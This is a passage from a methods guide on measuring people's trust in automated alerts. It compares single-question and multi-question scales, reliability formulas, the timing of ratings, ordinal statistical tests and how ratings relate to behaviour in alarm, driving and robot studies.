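One question can also be enough to predict behaviour. *Trust in automated vehicles* cites a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between drivers' answers to a single trust question and how often they looked up to monitor the automation.

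### What a single question loses

An owner who rates her alarm 5 on Tuesday might rate it 6 on Wednesday, even though neither the alarm nor her opinion of it has changed. She may have been in a hurry, or hesitated between two numbers. Such slips partly cancel out over five questions, but a score based on one question includes the whole slip.

With only one question, the researcher also can't check the answer against others. If the owner misreads the scale and ticks 1 when she means 7, the mistake would stand out only if she had also answered similar questions, as a 1 would among four 7s on a five-question scale. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, needs at least two questions about the same thing, so a researcher with one process question and one performance question can't calculate it for either dimension. The researcher could calculate it for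 the pair, but a low value might only mean that the two dimensions differ.

The third loss is that the score depends on the wording of a single question. If owners interpret "reliably" differently, their ratings differ even when they expect the same of the alarm. Adding questions with different wordings would reduce this effect.

*Trust in automated vehicles* concludes that researchers should use one-item measures only when there is no alternative, and should support the findings with further studies. That is stricter than the evidence requires when measuring trust in a simple alert. The paper also recommends measuring trust repeatedly during use and lists time and effort among the criteria for choosing a measure, and both favour short questions.

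### How reliable one question is

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from random error. It runs from 0 to 1, and alpha is the usual estimate of it for a scale. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how reliability grows with the number of questions:

*R*ₖ = *k*·*R*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*R*₁)

Here *R*₁ is the reliability of one question and *R*ₖ that of a scale of *k* questions. An owner who expects a lot of her alarm tends to score high on every question, so the real differences add up in full, while the random errors partly cancel. To find out what one question is worth, a researcher can turn the formula round:

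*R*₁ = *R*ₖ / (*k* − (*k* − 1)·*R*ₖ)

If a five-question scale has a reliability of 0.90, the reliability of a single question is 0.90 / (5 − 4 × 0.90) = 0.90 / 1.40, or about 0.64. Dropping four of the five questions raises random error from 10% of the variation in scores to 36%.

If the questions are equally good and their errors are unrelated, as the formula assumes, 0.64 is also the average correlation between any two of them, which is rather high. Razin and Feigh recommend an average between 0.15 and 0.50, because questions that correlate more strongly may be redundant. If the average were 0.30, five questions would have a reliability of 0.68 and one question only 0.30. Replacing several questions with one therefore loses the least reliability when the questions are nearly the same, as they tend to be for a narrow subject.

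Published alphas give an idea of what to expect from trust questions. The last column of this table comes from the formula.

| Questions | Number | Alpha | Implied reliability of one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chancey's process statements | 5 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Jian survey, in ratings of three AI applications | 12 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Performance, Chinese scale, products people had used | 3 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
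| Process, Chinese scale, products people had used | 3 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The alpha for the Jian survey comes from an experiment in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, and the last two come from Cui and colleagues. The 0.67 may be too high for a process item because several of Chancey's statements resemble each other. People tend to answer similar sentences alike, which raises alpha without making any one question more accurate. The 0.35 may be too low because the three questions behind it cover different topics. A reliability of about 0.6 is a reasonable assumption when planning a study with a clearly worded item, but the researcher should also work out what would happen if it were 0.4.

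Random error matters much more for judging one person than for judging a group. Suppose ratings on the seven-point performance item have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a reliability of 0.64. The error in one rating then has a standard deviation of 1.2 × √(1 − 0.64) = 0.72, so an owner who answers 5 could plausibly have a true level anywhere from 3.6 to 6.4. Averaging five such questions would narrow the range to between 4.4 and 5.6. The mean of 50 owners has a margin of error of about 0.33 with one question and 0.28 with five. A manufacturer who wants the average rating of a new alarm therefore gains little from the longer scale, but a trainer who wants to identify the employees who distrust an alarm needs it.

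### How error shrinks correlations

Random error makes two things look less closely related than they are. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*ₓ·*R*ᵧ)

*R*ₓ and *R*ᵧ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose owners' expectations of their alarm have a true correlation of 0.50 with how often they leave pans unattended. The researcher measures expectations with one question (reliability 0.6) and counts unattended pans over several weeks (reliability 0.8). On average she will observe a correlation of 0.50 × √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.50 × 0.69, or about 0.35.

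Detecting a smaller correlation requires more people. Researchers often choose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The table shows how many people this requires when the true correlation is 0.50, using the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Measure of expectations | Reliability | Observed correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
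| No error in either measure | 1.0 | 0.50 | 30 |
| Five-question scale | 0.9 | 0.42 | 42 |
| One good question | 0.6 | 0.35 | 64 |
| One poor question | 0.35 | 0.26 | 110 |

The last three rows assume a reliability of 0.8 for the count of unattended pans. Replacing the scale with one good question requires 22 more participants, who may be easy to recruit for an online survey but impossible for a study of airline pilots.

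A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't undo the shrinkage. With 10,000 owners, she would still observe a correlation of about 0.35. If she knows both reliabilities, she can divide the observed correlation by √(0.6 × 0.8) to estimate the true one. She should report both the observed and corrected correlations, because an error in either reliability would make the corrected one wrong.

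The number of extra participants needed with one question also depends on the size of the effect, and Razin and Feigh advise using more questions if the expected effect is small. Suppose a researcher compares two alarm designs in separate groups. If the true difference between them is 1.5 standard deviations, she needs about 9 people per group with a scale whose reliability is 0.90 and about 12 with one question whose reliability is 0.64. If the difference is 0.3 standard deviations, she needs about 195 per group with the scale and 272 with the question. The proportional increase is similar in both cases, but recruiting 77 more people per group is much harder than recruiting 3 more.

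Some differences in trust are so large that one question would easily detect them. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 270 people read descriptions of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Trust scores for the two versions differed by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. But the researchers deliberately made the descriptions very different, and two versions of a real smoke alarm will seldom differ as much.

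### What repeated ratings can and cannot repair

A researcher can also reduce error by asking the same question several times and averaging the ratings. If trust stays the same and the errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula applies to repeated ratings as it does to multiple questions. The average of four ratings, each with a reliability of 0.6, then has a reliability of (4 × 0.6) / (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 0.86.

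In practice the gain is smaller, because people interpret the question the same way each time. Suppose 60% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences in expectations, 15% comes from how people interpret the wording, and 25% comes from temporary causes such as haste. Averaging four ratings of the same question cuts the temporary part to about 6% of the original variation but doesn't reduce the 15% from wording. The reliability of the average is then 60 / (60 + 15 + 6.25), or 0.74, and more repetitions can't raise it above 0.80. Five differently worded questions asked once would reach 0.88 if their errors were independent. People may also remember their last answer and repeat it, and then another rating adds almost no information.

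Trust itself may also change between ratings. In Abe and colleagues' study, the warning failed in trials 7 to 9, so averaging all 15 ratings would have hidden the change they wanted to observe. Averaging the ratings from trials 1 to 6 and comparing the result with trials 7 to 9 would show the change and still remove some of the error.

Repeating a question is most useful for comparing the same person's ratings before and after an event. If an owner reads "reliably" in an unusual way, she does so both before and after a false alarm, so subtracting one rating from the other removes the effect of her interpretation. A single item that is mediocre for ranking owners can therefore be quite good for measuring how an event affects them.

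### The main questionnaires

A researcher who decides on a longer scale has too many to choose from. Razin and Feigh identified 62, and researchers in about a third of the experiments they reviewed had also written their own. Their quality varies widely. Only 17% of the questionnaires that treat trust as one thing came with evidence of both reliability and validity (whether they measure what they are supposed to), compared with 54% of those that divide trust into several factors.

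The survey by Jian, Bisantz and Drury is the most widely used scale. They asked people how closely various words were related to trust and built 12 statements from the resulting clusters of words. Razin and Feigh found that these statements follow the clusters for trust between people, which differed from those for trust in machines. When people thought about machines, for example, "integrity" was no longer close to "honor". An owner who reads that her alarm "has integrity" may therefore think the statement is about how sturdily it is built.

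Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, also from 2000, has 25 statements in five groups, rated on a 12-point scale. Chancey and colleagues revised three of the groups in 2017 and matched reliability to performance, understandability to process, and faith to purpose. Cui and colleagues object that reliability is only part of performance, since an alarm can work consistently and still be unable to detect a slow fire.

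Körber based his questionnaire on Lee and See's dimensions and tested it more thoroughly than most. But expert reviewers in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) point out that he added two questions after the analysis and did not test the structure again on new data. The Jian survey meets only 6 of the database's 13 guidelines. Its reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements, because the original participants had judged single words.

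Two recent scales are short enough to be alternatives to single questions. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* introduces the S-TIAS, a three-statement version of the Jian survey. Its scores changed with the trustworthiness of an AI system and predicted, much as the full survey did, whether people intended to follow the system's recommendations. This fits the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives a reliability of about 0.80 for three average statements from a 12-statement survey with an alpha of 0.94. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, developed a scale with a four-statement short form, partly to replace the single questions that researchers had been writing for themselves. They had a generative AI system draft the statements, then tested them on ten experts, 30 lay people and a larger sample.

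| Questionnaire | Length | What it covers | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) | 12 | Trust and distrust | No separate scores for process and performance; wording drawn from trust between people; may arouse suspicion |
| Madsen and Gregor (2000) | 25 | Reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith, personal attachment | First tested on only 75 people, whose answers did not fall into the five intended groups |
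| Chancey and colleagues (2017) | Three of Madsen and Gregor's five groups | Performance, process, purpose | Leaves out ability; some statements are very similar |
| Körber (2018) | 17, plus 2 added later | Performance, process, purpose, general trust, familiarity, tendency to trust | Small samples; questions on understanding and on developers' intentions did not separate |
| S-TIAS (2025) | 3 | Overall trust | Cannot show whether low trust is about process or performance |
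| TAIGHA-S (2025) | 4 | Trust and distrust in health advice from AI | Would need new wording and new tests for an alert |

Neither short scale gives separate scores for process and performance, so neither can replace a pair of questions about them. For a longer measure of process, Chancey's five statements are the most direct starting point. For performance, Razin and Feigh suggest a six-question scale by Stephanie Merritt, which covers overall trust and trust in a system's capability. The scale's alpha has been between 0.87 and 0.92.

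### Whether process and performance are separate in people's answers

Two questions are worth asking only if people answer them differently. Factor analysis tests this by putting questions that people answer similarly into the same group, or factor. It needs several questions per dimension, so a researcher who asks only one question for each of two dimensions can't run it on her own data and has to rely on studies of longer scales.

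The most relevant study is *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, from 2024, because its participants used simple alerts. It combined four flight simulator experiments in which 129 students steered while an imperfect automated system warned them of faults. The students filled in both Chancey's scale and the Jian survey. Chancey's scale showed three distinct factors, which supports asking about process and performance separately. However, the analysis tested a grouping that the researchers had chosen in advance, and a good fit does not rule out other groupings. Statements with similar wording also tend to group together, even when they don't concern a separate dimension.

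Ratings of distinct factors can still change together. In one of the four experiments, a harder steering task lowered ratings of both performance and process but not of purpose, even though the alert was no less accurate. If performance and process had each been measured with a single question, both ratings would probably have fallen too. A researcher who saw this should not conclude that users understood the alert less.

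The study found that the trust statements in the Jian survey were only modestly related to the three factors in Chancey's scale, and that the distrust statements were related to none of them. The choice of questionnaire also changed the results of individual experiments. In one, people who did three tasks instead of two reported more trust on the Jian survey but about the same on Chancey's scale. A researcher therefore can't check her process and performance items by comparing them with the Jian survey, because a low correlation might mean only that the survey measures something else.

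Researchers disagree about why the distrust statements form a second factor. Some think distrust is a separate attitude, so a person can have a lot of both trust and distrust. Others think people respond differently to negative sentences, which would make the second factor a product of the wording. Either way, an average of all 12 answers is hard to interpret. A single positive statement avoids this problem because it doesn't measure distrust.

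Cui and colleagues' results give less support for using two questions. When 326 people rated highly automated cars, which almost none of them had used, process and performance formed a single factor that accounted for 54% of the variation, and purpose accounted for only another 6%. The same happened when 300 people rated a less automated car. Three factors appeared when those 300 people rated the navigation app on their phones, which nearly all of them had used.

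Experience may not be the reason for the third factor, because Cui and colleagues did not ask about the same product before and after use, and cars and navigation apps differ in many ways besides familiarity. It still makes sense that people who have never used a system can't separate how it works from how well it works. The third factor also barely met the cut-off, with an eigenvalue (the amount of variation it explains, counted in questions) of 1.06 against a minimum of 1, and it appeared only after the researchers had removed 10 of the 21 questions.

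If a researcher surveys people who are about to buy their first smoke alarm, she should expect the performance and process questions to measure much the same thing. She could ask only the performance question at first and add the process question once people have had the alarm for a while. If she wants to compare ratings before and after, she has to ask both questions both times, and she should treat a difference between the two ratings from the first survey with caution.

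The Chinese data also raise a doubt about what a process question measures. Among products people had used, the one remaining question on understandability grouped with questions on faith and benevolence, which belong to purpose, rather than with the other process questions. Similarly, in Körber's analysis, most questions on understanding and predictability merged with those on the developers' intentions. People who feel they understand a product may also think better of its makers. This probably matters little for a smoke alarm, whose purpose hardly anyone questions. But a low process rating for an alert from an employer or an advertiser may partly reflect suspicion of the sender's motives, and the researcher should include a purpose question to find out.

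Razin and Feigh compared studies and sorted the factors in many questionnaires into common categories, two of which resemble process and performance. The first, called the shared mental model, includes understanding and ease of use. The second is trust in the system's capability. Across four studies, the link between them was about 0.42 after allowing for other factors, on a scale where 1 means a perfect relationship. The results varied considerably, but they suggest two related dimensions rather than one.

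Even if the dimensions are separate, two single items may be too inaccurate to show this for one person. Suppose process and performance have a true correlation of 0.80, and each item has a reliability of 0.6. The attenuation formula gives an observed correlation of 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48. A researcher might conclude that the dimensions have little in common, even though most of the gap between 0.48 and 1 is random error.

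The difference between an owner's two ratings is less reliable still. For two items with the same reliability *R*, the same spread and an observed correlation *r*, the reliability of the difference is:

(*R* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

With these numbers, the reliability of the difference is (0.6 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 0.23, so more than three-quarters of the variation in the differences is error. With two scales of reliability 0.9, the observed correlation would be 0.72 and the reliability of the difference 0.64. A researcher can use single items to say that a group rates performance higher than process, but not to sort individual owners into those who need an explanation and those who need a better alarm, unless the gap between an owner's two ratings is very large or persists over many trials.

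### A rule for choosing

One question per dimension is enough if the researcher can answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Do people in a pilot group understand the question in the same way when they explain it in their own words?
2. Will she draw conclusions about groups, or about changes over many trials, and not about single ratings by individuals?
3. Can she recruit about one and a half times as many people as she would need with a good scale, or is the effect she expects so large that she would have people to spare?

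If any answer is no, she should use at least three differently worded questions for each dimension, the minimum Razin and Feigh recommend. When a study needs both frequent ratings and a dependable score for each person, she can ask the single items after every trial and the longer scales once at the end. The longer scales should include the single items with the same wording, so she can see how well those items stand in for the rest.

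## Collecting, analysing and checking the ratings

### What to tell participants

A researcher's description of an alert can change how people rate it. If she tells owners that a smoke alarm is right nine times out of ten, their first performance ratings will mostly show whether they believed her. It is safer to say only that the alarm can make mistakes and let people find out how often it does.

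Telling participants which mistakes to expect can affect their ratings. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) had 70 students use a simulated car that drove itself and sounded an alert when they had to take over. For one group, four of the eight alerts were false. For another, the alert failed to sound on four of eight occasions. The researchers told each group beforehand which kind of failure to expect, so the instructions as well as the alerts could have caused differences between the groups' ratings. Telling all participants that both kinds of failure may happen would avoid this.

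Participants also need something at stake, because trust, as Lee and See define it, requires that a person could be harmed. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* argues that trust affects how people respond to an alarm only if they have a clear choice about depending on it and recognise the risk of not doing so. Researchers can create a mild risk in the laboratory by deducting money for each fault a participant misses. People who rate the alarm in their own home already have something at stake.

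### When to ask

A rating before use shows what people expect of the alarm, based on its reputation and the instructions, and the researcher needs it to measure change. The final rating shows how much they trust the alarm at the end, but it can depend heavily on the last few events. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) found that ratings collected after a session with a robot did not show an early loss of trust.

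In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues tested how the order of a robot's successes and failures affects ratings of its competence. They showed 53 people six videos of a robot fetching furniture parts. Everyone saw the same two successes, two partial successes and two failures, but in one of three orders. People rated the robot's competence from 1 to 7 after each video and again at the end.

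| Order of the videos | Mean of the six ratings | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Failures first | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Failures in the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 |
| Failures last | 3.61 | 2.18 |

The average of the six ratings was about the same in every group, but the final rating was much lower when the failures came last. Luebbers and colleagues attribute this to memory and advise researchers to average several ratings or continue the study for a while after a failure. The low final rating may also have been sensible. A robot that has just failed twice in a row may be breaking down, so people should give recent failures more weight when predicting what it will do next.

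The choice of rating therefore depends on the research question. The average describes trust over the whole study, and the final rating describes what people expect at that point, which is what the performance item measures. A researcher comparing two alarms should have both make mistakes at the same points in the study, because early mistakes can matter as well as late ones. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which severe errors at the start damaged trust more than severe errors at the end.

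Asking for a rating only after each alert leaves out the hazards that didn't trigger one. The owner of a smoke alarm would give a rating each time burnt toast set it off, but none after a fire it missed. In an experiment, the researcher can ask after every trial, whether or not there was an alert. In a home study, the researcher can add a question at the end of each month.

### Naming the alert

Many alerts are part of a larger machine, and people may rate the whole machine rather than the alert. Avetisyan and colleagues asked, "How much do you trust the AV?" (automated vehicle). A driver who liked how the car drove but had just heard a false alert had to combine both opinions in one number.

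Separate questions help, but ratings of the two systems can still affect each other. In *Experimental Investigation of Simultaneous Use of Automation and Alert Systems*, Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues (2014) had 40 students search for a letter on one screen while an automated system steered a vehicle along a line on another. The steering sometimes failed for ten seconds, and a separate alert flashed a red frame to signal that the students should take over. In one 12-minute trial the alert detected every failure, in another it missed half of them, and in a third it detected them all but gave an equal number of false alarms. After each trial, students rated the steering and the alert separately from 1 (extremely untrustworthy) to 7 (extremely trustworthy).

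False alarms and missed alerts both lowered trust in the alert. Missed alerts also lowered trust in the steering (*p* < 0.001), although it had failed as often as in the other trials. False alarms did not lower trust in the steering. Students whose steering failed eight times per trial trusted the alert about as much as those whose steering failed four times. In a second experiment with 38 students, trust in the steering was again lower when alerts were missed, but the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06).

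Maehigashi and colleagues conclude that the students confused the two kinds of trust. The students may instead have known which system was which. When the alert did not sound, the vehicle left the line and they lost points, so the same steering failure had worse consequences. They may also have watched the steering more closely and noticed more of its faults. Either way, a researcher who asked only about the steering would have recorded a drop in trust that the alert had caused.

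Giving each part of a system its own name and voice may help keep people's trust ratings of the parts separate. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had a different named voice for each room. After 12 trials without errors, the living room lights began to fail 40% of the time. Students rated their trust for a specific room and task, such as how far they had trusted the aid to set the bedroom lights, with trust defined as believing the aid was accurate.

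| Mean trust (0 to 100) | Before the failures | After the failures |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: other rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: other rooms | 45 | 42 |

When there was one voice, trust in the other three rooms rose, although nothing about them had changed. When there were four voices, the small change in the other rooms was not significant. Most earlier studies found instead that one faulty part lowers trust in the parts around it, so a researcher can't predict the direction of the error and correct for it.

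For an alert in a car, the researcher could play the sound and say, "The next questions are about this warning sound and not about how the car drives." She can also ask one question about the driving. If those ratings change when only the alert has changed, she knows that people's opinions of the two are affecting each other.

### Ordering the questions

The process and performance ratings come before the frequency question and the knowledge test, but the order of the two ratings also matters. An owner who has just admitted that she doesn't know what sets off her alarm may feel that she can't expect much of it. Half the participants should answer the process question first, and the other half the performance question. Each person should keep the same order throughout, so that the effect of a change in order can't be mistaken for a change in trust. Comparing the two halves then shows whether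 order affected the ratings.

If the study also records decisions, people should make each decision before they rate the system. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) paused each video of an automated car and asked whether the viewer would take over. Viewers then saw what the car did, could change their decision, and then rated their trust. If they had rated their trust first, they might have chosen whatever fitted that rating.

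### Repeating a rating during a task

One way to track trust while people are busy is to ask for ratings at fixed intervals. Drivers in Avetisyan and colleagues' study rated their trust from 0 to 10 on a phone every 25 seconds during two drives of about 15 minutes each, which gives about 70 ratings per person at known times. Most of these ratings would have come when nothing had just happened, and the first rating after an alert could come up to 25 seconds later.

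Buttons let people respond immediately. In Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019), *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, 19 students pressed one button on the steering wheel to raise their trust rating by a level and another to lower it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating started at 3 in each three-minute trial. The average rating was 3.51 when the car sounded an alarm for all four hazards and 3.18 when it sounded none.

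A driver who leaves the level at 3 may feel neutral or may have forgotten the buttons. Presses are also hard to link to events. After a false alarm late in the trial, students lowered their trust rating within ten seconds in 21 of 75 trials, but raised it in 17. Ratings also changed when nothing was happening. Of 275 trials with a quiet stretch of at least 30 seconds, 86 included a rise about halfway through such a stretch and 51 included a fall. A researcher therefore has to compare presses after an alert with presses during equally long periods without one.

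In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), people reported whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, which distinguished "no change" from a missing report. They had to wait at least ten seconds between reports, and the simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without one. These reports gave only the direction of change, so people also filled in a 14-question scale before each session to set a starting level. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people moved a slider whenever they liked, and the timing of their ratings helped show which of the robot's actions had prompted them. This method works best with people who are willing to answer often.

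Every rating also takes attention from the task. If each answer takes five seconds, a driver who answers every 25 seconds spends a fifth of the drive answering. Workload researchers have used quick ratings like these for decades. *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996) found that ratings given during a task correlated with ratings given afterwards, so hurried answers can still be informative. But other researchers note that giving ratings during a task can increase people's workload or make them do the main task worse, and Luebbers and colleagues add that frequent questions can bore or tire them.

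When participants are rating an alert system, a rating prompt can also act as an alert. A driver who looks up at a phone prompt for a rating may notice a hazard that the car missed. Researchers should also wait until the driver has dealt with the hazard before asking for a rating. To find out how much the questions interfere, they can have some participants do the task without them and compare their performance and final ratings with everyone else's. For a simple alert that sounds every few minutes, one rating of each dimension after each trial is usually enough.

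### A worked example

In this invented example, eight people rate an alert from 1 to 7 before and after someone explains what sets it off. The last two columns show the lower of each person's two ratings.

| Person | Process before | Process after | Performance before | Performance after | Lower before | Lower after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
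| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 5.125 | 5.0 | 4.75 | 3.5 | 4.625 |

The mean for process rises from 3.5 to 5.125, and the mean for performance falls from 5.0 to 4.75. A sign test shows whether chance could easily produce such changes. It compares the number of people whose scores rose with the number whose scores fell, ignoring those whose scores stayed the same. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if rises and falls were equally likely. All eight people's process scores rose, so *p* = 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. If one of the eight scores had fallen instead, *p* would have been about 0.07.

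On performance, two people's ratings fell and six did not change, so *p* = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, the smallest value that two changes can give. Eight people were therefore too few to tell whether the explanation affected performance ratings, and the result is not evidence that it had no effect.

The researcher may also want to say that the explanation affected process more than performance. One significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that, so she has to compare the two changes within each person. Here everyone's process rating went up and no one's performance rating did, so all eight differences have the same sign and *p* is again about 0.008.

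If she had averaged each person's two ratings into one trust score, every person's score would have gone up, and the mean would have risen from 4.25 to 4.94. She would have reported that the explanation increased trust, without showing that two people expected less of the alert afterwards and none expected more.

An average fits a theory in which strength in one dimension makes up for weakness in another. The lower rating fits Liu and Hiraoka's rule that one unsatisfied dimension is enough for distrust. The lower rating rises from 3.5 to 4.625, so by their rule the explanation helped, though less than the process ratings suggest. The weaker dimension also changed. Before the explanation, nobody rated performance lower than process. Afterwards, seven of the eight people rated performance equal to or lower than process, so a second explanation could raise the lower rating only for person 5.

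Using the lower rating also has drawbacks. It assumes that a 4 for process means as much as a 4 for performance. The result tends to be too low, because a rating that someone accidentally ticked too low is often the lower of the two. Since researchers have not settled which theory is right, a report should give the two separate results first and state the theory that justifies any combined score.

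To help rule out practice or politeness as the reason for the higher process ratings, the researcher needs a second group that hears an unrelated talk of the same length.

### Tests for ordered categories

Ratings are ordered categories. A 6 means more agreement than a 5, but the step from 3 to 4 may differ in size from the step from 5 to 6. Suppose two owners rate one alarm 3 and 6, and two others rate another alarm 4 and 4. The first alarm has the higher mean, 4.5 against 4. But the step from 3 (mild disagreement) to 4 (neutral) may be larger than the other steps. If it is four times as large, the second alarm has the higher mean.

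The sign test avoids this problem because it uses only the direction of each change. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the changes and can usually detect smaller effects, but using it means assuming that going from 2 to 4 is a bigger change than going from 5 to 6. Both tests give a *p* of 0.008 for the process ratings in the example.

| Comparison | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Same people, two occasions | Sign test or Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
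| Same people, three or more occasions | Friedman test |
| Two separate groups | Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test |
| Three or more separate groups | Kruskal-Wallis test |
| Many ratings per person, or several influences at once | Ordinal regression that allows for differences between people |

Researchers can easily pick a test from the wrong row. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) compared trust before and after people worked with robots, under good and interrupted communications, and used a Kruskal-Wallis test on the four sets of ratings. That test treats the sets as coming from four separate groups, although the same people gave the ratings before and after. The study analysed some individual questions more soundly, by calculating how much each person's answer had changed and comparing those changes between the two conditions with a rank-sum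 test.

Many researchers analyse ratings with ordinary averages and tests designed for measurements such as height. Freel and colleagues did so with a five-point trust rating from 364 people, and justified it by the large sample and the nearly symmetrical spread of answers. A large sample makes the *p*-values trustworthy, but the steps between points on the scale may still be unequal. It is reasonable to report means, because readers understand them, and to check the conclusion with a test from the table. Where people have given dozens of ratings each, the researcher should first reduce them to one number per person or use the regression, because 70 ratings from one driver provide less evidence about drivers in general than one rating from each of 70 drivers.

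### Checking the ratings against behaviour

In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) found little sign that people who trust an alarm more respond to it more often, or that trust partly explains why a reliable alarm gets more responses than an unreliable one.

The 56 participants did sums to order chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system checked containers, showing a red light if it detected a fault and a green light if it didn't. Participants could click to repair a container but could not check whether the light was right. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one. The alarm had a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.40 in all five groups, but faults were more common in some groups than in others, so the PPV was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

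Participants first practised on 100 containers and heard a sound whenever they made a wrong decision. They then estimated how many alarms had been right and wrong, which gave their perceived PPV. They marked their trust in the alarms on a 20-centimetre line, and again after the first block of work. Wiczorek and Manzey compared this second trust rating with responses in the next block.

Perceived PPV followed the true PPV fairly closely, though people overestimated it for the worst alarm and underestimated it for the two best. People also responded to more alarms as the PPV rose, and to over 90% of them in the two best groups. But trust was highest for the best alarms, lowest for the one that was right half the time, and somewhat higher for the alarms that were nearly always wrong.

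Perceived PPV correlated with responses at 0.65, while trust correlated with responses at only 0.35 and with perceived PPV at 0.30. Wiczorek and Manzey then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. If people responded to reliable alarms because they trusted them, holding trust constant should greatly weaken the link between perceived PPV and responses. Based on the reported correlations, the link would weaken only from 0.65 to about 0.60.

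Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people worked out which response earned the most points, without needing to trust the alarm. The results support this only in part. When fewer than half the alarms are right, repairing a container loses points on average, so people in the 10% and 30% groups would have earned the most points by ignoring every alarm. Instead, they responded to roughly the share of alarms that they believed were right. They used what they knew about the alarm, but not in the way that would have maximised their points.

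Measurement error may also explain part of the result, but not all of it. A single mark on a line contains a good deal of random error. If the trust rating had a reliability of 0.6, correcting for the error would raise the share of the effect mediated by trust from about 8% to about 14%. Even with a reliability of 0.35, the share would be only about 28%.

The wording probably did more harm. Users know to ignore an alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten, but they have to guess when it is right half the time. Wiczorek and Manzey think the trust ratings mainly reflected this predictability, which would explain why they were lowest at middling PPVs. They also analysed the ratings for straight-line relationships, and trust that falls and then rises with the PPV will look almost unrelated to it. Participants could not check the alarms either, so they had little chance to understand how the system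 worked. Wiczorek and Manzey note that a single trust rating can't separate process from other dimensions.

Other experiments did find a role for trust, including Chancey and Handley's, in which people rated performance, process and purpose separately. *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, a study of 44 people, found that trust partly explained why people agreed more often with a reliable system, but not why they reacted faster to it. This disagreement between experiments is a reason to ask specific questions rather than a general one. "When this alarm sounds, I expect there to be a real danger" is much closer to perceived PPV, which predicted responses in Wiczorek and Manzey's study, than to the trust rating, which did not predict them.

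Behavioural measures can also mislead. In Maehigashi and colleagues' second experiment, students who had seen the automated steering work well responded more slowly to the first alert. A researcher who measured only response times might have concluded that the students distrusted the alert, when they probably trusted the steering too much to watch it. In a drone experiment with 68 people, reported in Jackson, Sato and colleagues' *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (2026), misses and false alarms lowered trust by similar amounts, but people complied more with the system that missed hazards and relied more on the one that gave false alarms. Because alerts with similar trust ratings can produce different behaviour, researchers should record what people do both when the alert sounds and while it is silent.

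Ratings and behaviour also don't always change at the same speed. Ayoub and colleagues showed 42 people ten videos of an automated car, which always succeeded for one group and always failed for the other. They then showed them 20 videos in which the car succeeded 70%, 80% or 95% of the time. In both groups, ratings quickly came to match the car's accuracy, but decisions about taking over still depended on the first ten videos. The ratings may still be accurate when this happens, but a researcher who wants to know how people will behave some time after an explanation has to observe their behaviour then.

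### What to report

A reader can judge a study of this kind only if the report states:

- the exact wording of each question, the labels on its scale, and the language if people answered in translation
- which system the questions named, and whether people also rated the machine around it
- what participants knew about the alert's purpose and mistakes, and what they stood to lose
- the hit rate, false alarm rate and PPV during the study, when the mistakes occurred, and how many alerts each person experienced
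- when people gave each rating, in what order they answered the questions, and whether they had to interrupt a task to do so
- how many people took part, how many the researcher left out and why, and how many ratings are missing
- how many people chose each answer, for process and performance separately
- which tests the researcher used, how she handled people whose ratings did not change, and which comparisons she had planned before seeing the data
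- the theory behind any combined score
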